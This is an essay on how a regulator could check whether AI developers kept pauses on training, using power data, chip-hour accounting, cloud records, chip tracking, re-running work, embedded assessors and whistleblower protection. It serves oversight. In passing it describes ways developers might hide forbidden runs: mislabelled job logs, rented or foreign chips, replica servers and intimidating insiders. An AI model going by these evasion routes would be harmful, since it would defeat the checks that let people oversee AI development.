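Some RL systems might still leave a pattern in a site's power use. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measured power separately for the generating and training phases on 32 H100s. If all the chips in a cluster switch between phases together, the site's power could rise and fall with each round. But a round can take minutes, and Kimpson and colleagues' program looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds. The Olmo team also let the two groups of chips work without waiting for each other at every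 step, which would blur any pattern.

Power records would be more useful for checking Anthropic's delay, which covers pretraining, than OpenAI's August pause, which covered RL. To show that a job was RL, an investigator needs evidence that the weights changed, such as saved copies of the model or a log of new weights being sent to the chips that generate outputs.

### Satellites and other sites

Satellites can photograph sites that inspectors can't enter. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and that infrared cameras can detect heat from the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what countries report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

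Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so an infrared image gives a rough indication of power use that the developer doesn't control. It could show that a supposedly closed hall was warm, or that generators were running at a site whose grid meter recorded little use. It can't show whether chips were running training or inference, and it captures only one moment. Weather and season also affect how a building looks in infrared. Images are probably most useful for finding a data centre that the developer hasn't mentioned, or for showing that an alleged one had no roof yet.

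A power meter at one site can't show what happened at another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. They were thinking of governments trying to evade a treaty, but a company could more simply rent chips elsewhere and move the forbidden run there.

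The earlier likelihood ratio of 0.17 for a quiet site assumed that the insider had named the right site. Suppose the developer has five similar sites and the run is equally likely to be at any of them. If the pause was broken, the chance that a given site is quiet is one-fifth of 5% plus four-fifths of 30%, or 25%. If the pause was kept, the chance is 30%. One quiet site then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.83 and lowers the probability of a breach from 44% to 40%. If the sites' other work varies independently, all five would have to be quiet for the ratio to return to 0.17. The regulator should therefore ask for readings from every site over the same dates, including sites that the developer rents.

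## Can the developer's chip-hours, owned and rented, be accounted for?

A regulator that knows how busy the developer's sites were can ask what kept them busy. Compute accounting compares the computing a developer had available with the uses it can show for it. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour, because cloud companies bill in chip-hours. The balance is:

unexplained chip-hours = owned + rented − shown uses − idle time

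In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed checking compliance with rules on large training runs by tracking specialised AI chips and having their owners prove what the chips had done. In compute accounting as Scher and Thiergart describe it, the owner must show only that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Here is an invented account for a developer with 100,000 chips of its own, covering the 30 days from 1 to 30 March.

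| Entry | Million chip-hours | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Owned: 100,000 chips for 720 hours | 72 | Purchase and delivery records, site counts |
| Rented | 5 | Cloud invoices, reservations and payments |
| Total available | 77 | |
| Inference for customers | 38 | Job logs, customers' bills |
| Permitted training and research | 14 | Job logs, saved models |
| Evaluations and security testing | 9 | Job logs, test results |
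| Idle time, repairs and restarts | 12 | Job logs, maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 4 | |

The developer has explained 73 million of its 77 million chip-hours, which leaves a gap of 4 million, or 5%. If each chip carries out 400 trillion operations a second, the missing chip-hours could supply about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is too few for a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. At that rate, a run that large would need about 69 million chip-hours, or 90% of the developer's total.

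A smaller run could be hidden in the accounts. R7, the run in the earlier hypothetical allegation, would have used 8,000 chips for two weeks, or 2.7 million chip-hours. But a 5% error in the records would leave the same gap even without a hidden run. Power readings wouldn't settle the matter either, because even under Kimpson and colleagues' strictest assumptions, they can't rule out hidden work of about 6% of capacity.

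The account becomes much more precise if it covers only the second hall from 9 to 23 March, where and when the insider said R7 ran. The 8,000 chips there had 2.7 million chip-hours available over those two weeks, so a 5% error would be only about 130,000 chip-hours. If R7 ran in that hall, the developer would have to find another explanation for nearly every hour. If the developer can show that the chips were doing something else, the insider was wrong about either the run or its location. Only the company-wide account, which has a larger error, can help determine whether R7 ran elsewhere.

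### Counting the chips a developer owns

The count should start with the companies that sold the chips, because their records don't depend on the developer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could follow a sample of chips through purchase orders, shipping documents and warehouse logs. The auditor would need records from resellers and server builders such as Dell and Super Micro as well as from Nvidia, because some customers don't buy from Nvidia directly. People can forge documents or buy through a company with hidden owners, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as the least effective way to establish where chips are.

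Inspectors can visit a site and compare serial numbers with the records, but this check can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme included replacing the smuggled servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. If inspectors found replicas at a paused developer's site, the real chips could be running somewhere else.

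Public information provides a rough check on the number of chips a developer declares. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it could identify held only 15% of the chips. Such an estimate might show that a developer owns far more chips than it has declared, but not where the others are. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as forbidden training runs get smaller, because a small site looks like any other building and employs few people who could report it.

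Even an honest count of chips can give the wrong number of chip-hours. A delivered chip may spend weeks in a warehouse. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips started work only on 16 March, the developer had 1.8 million fewer chip-hours than the table assumes, and the gap shrinks to 2.2 million, which on paper is too small for R7. Counting the same chips twice widens the gap. If a subsidiary owns 2,000 of the chips and bills the parent company for using them, the regulator might enter them as both owned and rented, which would add 1.4 million chip-hours that never existed.

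An old chip also does less computation in an hour than a new one. The regulator should keep a separate account for each type of chip, or a gap on slow chips will look more serious than it is.

### What the job logs can explain

Most of the evidence about how a developer used its own chips comes from the job scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips. Its log typically records who submitted a job, how many chips it occupied, and when it started and stopped. An investigator can add up the logged chip-hours and compare the total with the chip-hours that the site's chips could have supplied over the same period.

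Idle time needs evidence too, because the developer could otherwise report any unexplained chip-hours as idle. A gap of 4 million chip-hours equals about 5,600 chips idle all month. Broken chips alone couldn't explain that many. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 chips would replace about 37 in 30 days. But a single failure can interrupt a job on thousands of other chips, so restarts may take a lot of time. The log should show when each restart happened.

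The developer controls these logs and could change them. It could also record the correct number of hours but mislabel the work. If someone recorded R7 as an evaluation, R7 would add nothing to the gap. The regulator should ask early for backup copies and compare the logs with records that other people made for other reasons, such as test results the evaluation team circulated at the time.

### What a cloud invoice proves

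An invoice from a cloud company shows who bought computing capacity, how much, and for which dates. It is good evidence because the seller has its own copy and the payment usually appears in a bank's records. But the invoice doesn't show what the customer did with the chips. Two weeks on 8,000 chips can cost the same whether the customer trained a model, tested one, or left the machines idle.

Customers who reserve chips commonly pay for them even if they don't use them. Some of the 5 million rented chip-hours may therefore have been idle, and the cloud company's allocation logs can show which machines the developer actually started. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that combine these logs with bills and usage data. The cloud company would add up all of a customer's jobs, check the total against the hours it billed, and estimate the number of operations:

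operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

At a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, the figure for R7 is about 4 × 10^24 operations. An equally demanding evaluation would give the same figure.

Payment dates may also mislead. A developer might pay in December for chips it uses in March, or pay in March for chips it will use next year. A cloud company that invests in a developer may provide part of its investment as computing credits, which the developer uses without making a bank transfer. The investigator should ask for records of chip use between 9 and 23 March, regardless of when or how the developer paid.

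If the developer rents through a reseller, the cloud company may know only the reseller's name. A subsidiary or business partner could also hold the account. The investigator can instead ask the large cloud companies which customers used several thousand chips throughout the two weeks, since there can't be many. That search fails if the developer spread the work over several providers, because each would see only moderate use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

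Foreign sites are harder to check. A regulator in California may have no power to demand records from a cloud company in Malaysia. It can still require the developer to hand over its own copies of the contract and bills, but those copies would not come from an independent source.

### Do cloud companies have to know their customers?

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreigners who open or keep accounts (Justia, 2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

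The department has since approached the problem by regulating the chips. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, American export controls did not directly regulate cloud access. A new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the result as much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. A data centre that wants these chips now has a strong reason to find out who owns its customers.

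The November rule could also help account for chips at American developers' foreign sites. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. Those reports should provide a dated record of some of the chips that an American developer keeps abroad. A state regulator would have to ask the federal government for the reports.

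Congress is also considering the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the IANS news story *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

All of these measures were aimed at foreign customers, especially Chinese ones. They do little to help a regulator account for chips that an American developer rents from an American cloud company. The regulator needs a subpoena or the developer's consent to do that.

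### Why cautious assumptions make honest developers look guilty

A developer could try to close a gap by exaggerating how long its permitted work took. To guard against this, the regulator can count the operations that the work required and calculate how many chip-hours it should have needed. Baker and colleagues give the formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

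Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves, is usually well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Some services also accept lower utilisation to answer customers faster. The regulator has to choose a figure without knowing how efficiently the developer's engineers used the chips.

Suppose that in the example, inference required 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and each chip ran at 10% of its theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second. The developer would then actually have spent 38 million chip-hours on inference. The table shows how much of that time the regulator would accept under different assumptions.

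| Assumed utilisation | Inference accepted (million chip-hours) | Total unexplained (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 4 |
| 15% | 25 | 17 |
| 20% | 19 | 23 |

If the regulator assumes 20%, nearly a third of the developer's computing looks suspicious, although nothing about its work has changed. The regulator still has a reason to prefer the higher figure, because if the developer's engineers could secretly reach 20%, they would finish the inference in 19 million chip-hours and have the other 19 million free. A cautious regulator therefore assumes that the developer is very efficient, which leaves a developer with average engineers unable to account for some of its chip-hours.

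Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice for similar work, instead of a large overestimate. For training, they note that about 50% is already common. They also suggest helping the developer reach the assumed level, possibly with compensation. In an investigation of one company, an expert could more simply watch the developer run a sample of the same work and measure its utilisation. The sample would have to resemble March's work, because utilisation varies with demand, as in a service that is busy by day and quiet at night.

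Counting operations from physical measurements leads to a similar problem. During training, chips often recalculate a result because that is quicker than storing it and fetching it again. If recalculation adds a third to the number of operations, a regulator that ignores it will be unable to explain a quarter of the chips' activity. But if the regulator allows too much for recalculation, a dishonest developer could hide other work in the excess.

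### How large a gap should raise the alarm?

Nuclear inspectors call this kind of gap "material unaccounted for". It is the difference between the amount of uranium or plutonium a plant should have according to its books and the amount that inspectors and operators measure. In a plant that processes powders or liquids, the difference is rarely zero even if nobody has stolen anything, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks inside the pipes. Inspectors must therefore decide whether a shortfall is larger than measurement error can reasonably explain.

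A regulator can use the same approach, raising the alarm if the gap in the developer's account exceeds a threshold. Suppose errors in the account follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 million chip-hours, so that about two-thirds of honest accounts come within 2 million chip-hours of balancing. The table compares three thresholds under this invented error, and its last column adds a run four times as large as R7.

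| Alarm threshold (million chip-hours) | Honest developers who set it off | Chance of catching R7 | Chance of catching a run of 11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 5% | 99% |

A threshold of 2 million catches R7 nearly two times in three but wrongly flags about one honest developer in six. Raising it to 6 million almost eliminates false alarms but misses R7 in 19 cases out of 20. No threshold does well on both counts when the error is nearly as large as the run. Better records would improve both rates. The large run is easy to catch at any of these thresholds.

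The regulator should choose the threshold before it sees the account, just as it should write down its prior before a report arrives.

A bell curve around zero also makes a large gap look like stronger evidence than it is. Staff probably forget to record jobs more often than they record them twice, so honest accounts will tend to show a positive gap. If the average honest gap were 2 million, the share of honest developers above a threshold of 4 million would rise from 2.3% to 16%. The regulator can check for this by drawing up the same account for February, before the pause began. If February also has a gap of about 4 million, March's gap is probably due to the developer's usual record-keeping errors. If February balances to within a few hundred thousand, something changed in March that the developer should be able to explain.

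Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to an unclear finding by measuring a nuclear facility's whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive but can settle the question. A regulator cannot remeasure past chip-hours this way. Plutonium that was in a tank in March may still be there in May, but a regulator who recounts the chips in May has only records to show how they were used in March.

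### Checking the declared work itself

Even if the declared uses add up to all the chip-hours, this clears the developer only if those uses were real. An expert can test this by re-running some of the work. For training, Baker and colleagues describe starting from one saved copy of the model, repeating the training up to the next saved copy, and checking that the results match. For inference, the expert gives the model a random sample of the original inputs and compares its outputs with the original ones.

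A few samples can be enough to detect a false entry. Suppose the developer recorded R7 as an evaluation, and it makes up 2.7 million of that entry's 9 million chip-hours, or 30%. If the expert picks ten chip-hours at random from the entry, there is a 97% chance that at least one belongs to R7. If the expert instead sampled from all 61 million chip-hours of declared work, a 95% chance would take nearly 70 samples. These figures assume that a false entry always fails the test, which is optimistic. Baker and colleagues list several ways a record could pass while overstating the computing involved, such as claiming that work was repeated when it was done only once, and they consider the defences against them unfinished.

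Honest work may also fail the test, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order on a second run, which slightly changes the rounding errors. An expert needs to know how large an innocent mismatch can be. The test also requires the inputs, the model version and the settings of the random number generators, which the developer can't produce later unless it saved them at the time.

Of the stronger methods, re-running is nevertheless the one a regulator could most easily try now, in a simple form. An embedded assessor could choose jobs from the log and watch the developer's engineers repeat them on the company's own machines. This would probably expose a crude lie, such as logging an "evaluation" that never produced test results. It would be much less reliable if the developer had tampered with the machines, which is why Baker and colleagues want a separate cluster that both sides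 trust.

Shavit's original design went further by having the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data and intermediate copies of the model, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the transcripts. If R7 used 8% of the developer's chips and each of them had saved a snapshot during the run, a sample of 36 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. For a run on 80 chips, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,700. Shavit accepted that the design could not catch small runs, and that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

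Meters built into the chips could make the chip-hour count more trustworthy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no working prototypes exist yet.

Another approach is to use network taps to record the data that travels between chips or in and out of a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines these taps with re-running. The taps would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each piece of work, while the developer kept the data. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching data re-run in a sealed environment, so the developer couldn't rewrite its history after an insider came forward. Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in the draft. Cankaya also warns that a mismatch might come from a software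 fault or a cosmic ray, so the two sides need to agree in advance how to investigate one.

Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the overall amount of training, are enough to expose secret AI development. The objection is fair when the opponent is a hostile government and the rules are detailed. But a total is still useful for a pause that forbids only very large runs, as the 69 million chip-hours in the example show. Taps do not cover undeclared computing resources. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic that enters or leaves a cluster, but leaves that problem aside.

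Location checks are meant to help with that problem, and they are closer to use. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with a code that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within that time must come from within about 100 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But someone who controls the network can distort the timing, and a chip that is switched off or still in its box can't reply.

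American law may soon require such checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, and in November lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip-export measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

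The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose periodic site audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a predictable inspection. The act would also not cover chips that never leave the United States, where the developers that paused in 2026 are based. The regulator still depends on sellers' records and on people who have been inside the building to account for those chips.

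## Who else can be asked without exposing the insider?

Records can show that chips were busy and who paid for them, but the people who worked on the job know what it was for. Anyone else the regulator questions may confirm or contradict the insider, but may also let the developer know that someone has talked. If the developer works out who it was, it can punish the insider, and it also learns which records and colleagues the regulator will probably turn to next.

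### Who would have seen the run

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. Unlike tamper-proof chips, neither needs new technology. Their weakness is that everything depends on the people who took part in the violation: how many there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The regulator should therefore look for witnesses who would each have to lie about something different. For R7, the run in the earlier hypothetical allegation, they might include:

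| Witness | Could know first-hand | Usually couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the model | Whether R7 changed the weights | Whether someone approved an exception |
| Cluster operators | Which chips R7 used, and when it restarted | Whether the company meant to release the model |
| Storage administrators | How often the system saved a new copy of the model | What the copies were for |
| Finance and procurement staff | Extra rented chips or an unexplained budget | What the chips did |
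| Managers and lawyers | The exact terms of the pause, and any approvals | Whether staff obeyed |
| Staff who test new models | A new version that nobody should have been able to make | The exact dates of the training |
| The cloud company's technicians | Which machines the customer started | What the jobs did |
| The electricity company | How much power the site drew | Anything about the job |

No one in this table could establish the whole breach alone. A researcher and a manager together might, because the researcher knows what the job did and the manager knows what the pause allowed.

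Former employees are useful too, since the developer can no longer fire them. Someone who left in January can't say what happened in March but can explain how the company names its training jobs, who approves large ones and where the logs are. They may still have something to lose, such as shares in the company.

### Questions that don't point to anyone

The regulator should start with witnesses outside the developer, such as its electricity company. If the law allows it, the regulator should forbid them to tell the developer about the inquiry, so that the developer doesn't react to it.

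When the regulator approaches the developer, its questions should be much broader than the allegation. Suppose four people knew that R7 started at 02:10 on 9 March, while 300 knew that some large job was running that month (invented numbers). If the regulator mentions 02:10, the developer has four suspects. If it instead asks for every job on more than 5,000 chips between February and April, R7 is one entry on a long list. This protects the insider only if they haven't already complained about R7 to their manager, so the regulator should first ask the insider whether they have.

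The developer should provide this list in a formal written declaration before any interviews begin. The regulator can then interview several whole teams, including the insider's. The insider should get the same invitation and questions as everyone else, because colleagues would notice if the insider were left out. Ideally, the interviewer doesn't know who the insider is and so can't reveal it by accident.

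Interviewers should speak to each employee alone and, as far as possible, hold all the interviews on the same day, before people can compare notes. Employees should be able to bring their own lawyer, because a company lawyer in the room works for the company and will hear every answer.

If the declaration describes R7 as an evaluation, the investigator can ask a researcher what it measured, the testing team what the results were, and a storage administrator how many copies of the model the system saved. Training that saved a copy every six hours for two weeks would have produced 56 copies, whereas an evaluation doesn't need to save any. If the administrator remembers dozens of new copies, either the declaration or the administrator's memory is wrong, and the storage records may show which.

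Honest witnesses will disagree about small things, such as the date of a network failure. It's more suspicious if four people describe R7 in the same unusual words, though they may just have read the same company email.

Denials are stronger evidence when more people would have had to lie. Suppose everyone who took part in a forbidden run has a 10% chance of admitting it when questioned alone, and nobody confesses to a run that never happened. If the regulator questions five people who would have taken part and all deny it, the probability of a breach falls from the earlier 44% to 32%. If 20 deny it, the probability falls to 9%. These figures assume that each person decides independently whether to admit it. If one manager has told all 20 what to say, their denials are only slightly stronger evidence than a single denial.

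### One rumour, two witnesses

Confirmations raise the same problem. In the earlier example, 34 insiders reported a breach and 15 of them were right. Suppose the regulator questions one colleague of each insider, and each colleague has separate first-hand knowledge. If we assume, for illustration, that these colleagues confirm 60% of the true reports and 6% of the false ones, they confirm nine true reports and about one false one. A confirmed report is then 89% likely to be true.

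Now suppose that the insider and the colleague both heard the story from the same person. The colleague will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. If colleagues confirm 80% of the true stories and 70% of the false ones, because a few have noticed something that contradicts the rumour, a confirmation raises the probability that the story is true only from 44% to 47%. A third or fourth person who heard the same rumour would add just as little.

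Even moderate doubt about a colleague's independence makes their confirmation much weaker evidence. If there is a 30% chance that the colleague is only repeating what the insider heard, and people repeating a story confirm it 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the 89% drops to 64%. The investigator should therefore trace each witness's story back to someone who saw the event.

Two people can also make the same mistake without speaking to each other. If two cluster operators misread the same screen and take a large evaluation for training, their accounts will agree even though both are wrong. A cluster operator and an accountant are less likely to share an error than two cluster operators.

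Two Soviet scientists who revealed their country's secret biological weapons programme show how complicated independence between sources can be. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In October 1989, he defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was developing biological weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

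Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, was one of the officials in charge of receiving them. He defected to the United States in October 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He had held a more senior post than Pasechnik, and he described the same programme, including factories and weapons that Pasechnik had known less about.

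Alibek was not a fully independent witness. He had worked in the same organisation as Pasechnik, knew that Pasechnik had defected, and had helped prepare for inspectors acting on Pasechnik's information, so he could have guessed much of what the West already believed and repeated it. But he had run parts of the programme himself, and he was admitting his own role in it. His account was stronger corroboration where he described things he had done than where he passed on what colleagues had told him. Some of his later claims remain disputed, including that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with other viruses.

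The Soviet authorities also knew that Pasechnik was gone, so they knew roughly what he could have told the British. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek describes how Biopreparat prepared its sites to mislead the visitors. Pasechnik was safe in Britain by then, but an engineer who still works for the developer has no such protection. A regulator checking a six-week pause also can't wait three years for a second defector.

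### Could an embedded assessor see it?

An embedded assessor is already inside the company and doesn't depend on the insider for information. In September 2026, Amodei said the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI development was giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access." *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which gives evaluators the job of checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

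Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had started to receive this access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work and gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material. An investigator would need that information to check a claim about a secret training run.

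METR would be freer to state a conclusion than to publish the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. On similar terms, it might be able to announce that a forbidden run took place without publishing the job log.

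Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The last objection matters most for a pause, since a developer planning to break one could first restrict the assessor's access. But METR would notice the restriction, and a regulator could ask why it happened.

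OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but pointed out that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised on 12 September. Many safety researchers made the same complaint, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The details come from OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

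| Assessor | What it can see | Main limit as a witness |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Saved copies, task attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run to date | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, including saved copies from training, and records of changes to training; six people for four months | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
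| Transluce | A handful of models and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs; six weeks from early December | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR might be able to tell afterwards whether OpenAI started its largest planned RL run early. The August pause kept that run on hold, and if METR is now studying the same run, the dates on the saved copies of the model could show when training began. A smaller forbidden run would be outside METR's scope. Transluce could come across an internal model that nobody should have been training, but it couldn't publish results about it. Goodfire is close to the training, though Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. The published terms don't give any OpenAI assessor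 a list of every job on every cluster.

METR has the best chance of seeing a secret run at Anthropic, because its access there is the broadest. But that access is "employee-like", and many employees of a large developer can't see every project, so it may not be enough. The regulator should ask which clusters and logs the assessors could access during the pause.

The answer determines how much it means if an assessor saw nothing. If the assessor would have noticed a forbidden run 20% of the time, seeing nothing lowers the probability of a breach from 44% to 39%. With access to complete job lists and a 90% chance of noticing, it lowers the probability to 7%. (Both rates are invented.)

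A regulator may still be able to obtain evidence that an assessor can't publish, because a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering a subpoena. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members may therefore know things about internal models that Transluce can't publish, and the regulator could question them without contacting any engineer.

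Asking an assessor to look for R7 secretly would be risky, because these arrangements are largely voluntary and a developer that found out might end the assessor's access. An assessor that routinely reviews all large jobs during a pause protects the insider much better, because it would have looked at R7 anyway.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to assessors can also be dangerous for employees, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 suggests. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had also worked on it. None of the three has publicly alleged that OpenAI trained a model during a pause.

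Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that when The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that they had violated clear policies and that the decision to fire them was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

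Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, and that it told him this only verbally, without specifying what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says that in his exit call the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

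Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain the email incident in more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting. Wang later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source of an article about OpenAI's Astra model that The Information published on 1 September.

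OpenAI has not published the evidence for its account of the firings. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This wording suggests that OpenAI objected partly, though perhaps not mainly, to their contact with the evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

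The two sides may disagree more about what the rules were than about what happened. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and Korbak accepts that he talked to METR. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Wang's request to the IT department, the messages to METR and written policies from before the conversations could settle much of the dispute. Without them, an outsider can't establish whether OpenAI punished misconduct or used it as an excuse.

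A company can easily trace some contacts. In this case, OpenAI knew who was talking to METR because that was part of Korbak's job. If an assessor at any developer suddenly asked about R7, managers would suspect the assessor's official contacts first, even if someone else had mentioned the run. An innocent colleague might lose a job while the real insider escaped notice. Email and document systems can also record who opened a file, so an insider who looks up R7 to help the regulator may leave a trail.

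After a dismissal, both sides can also argue about the witness's credibility. Suppose a dismissed researcher reports R7 to a regulator. The developer can say that the researcher holds a grudge and mishandled confidential files, and the researcher can say that the company punishes its critics. Neither claim settles whether R7 ran. Mishandling files isn't evidence of lying, and a document opened without permission may still be genuine. If the researcher reported R7 before the dismissal, anger about losing the job can't have been the motive. A regulator should therefore give insiders a dated receipt for each report, which they can keep somewhere safe outside the company.

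The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are right, silence from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as it was at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant.

### When an inspection gives the insider away

A developer may not need to read anyone's messages to find out that someone reported it. If the regulator inspects only after a report, its arrival at the door is enough. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse this problem with a model that has three players. They call them the principal, the agent and the monitor, who here are the regulator, the developer and the insider. The game has four steps:

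1. The regulator commits to inspecting with probability p after a report and with probability q without one.
2. The developer decides whether to break the pause. It also threatens to punish the insider if an inspection takes place.
3. The insider sees whether the developer broke the pause and decides whether to report it.
4. The regulator inspects or doesn't. The developer sees the inspection but not the report, and carries out its threat if there was one.

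Suppose the insider gains b points if their report of a breach leads to an inspection, and loses r points if the developer punishes them. On average, reporting is worth p × (b − r) and staying silent is worth −q × r. The developer can therefore silence the insider with a threat of at least

r = p × b ÷ (p − q)

If the regulator never inspects without a report, q is zero and the required threat is b. The frightened insider doesn't report, so no inspection comes and the developer loses nothing, because it never has to carry out the threat.

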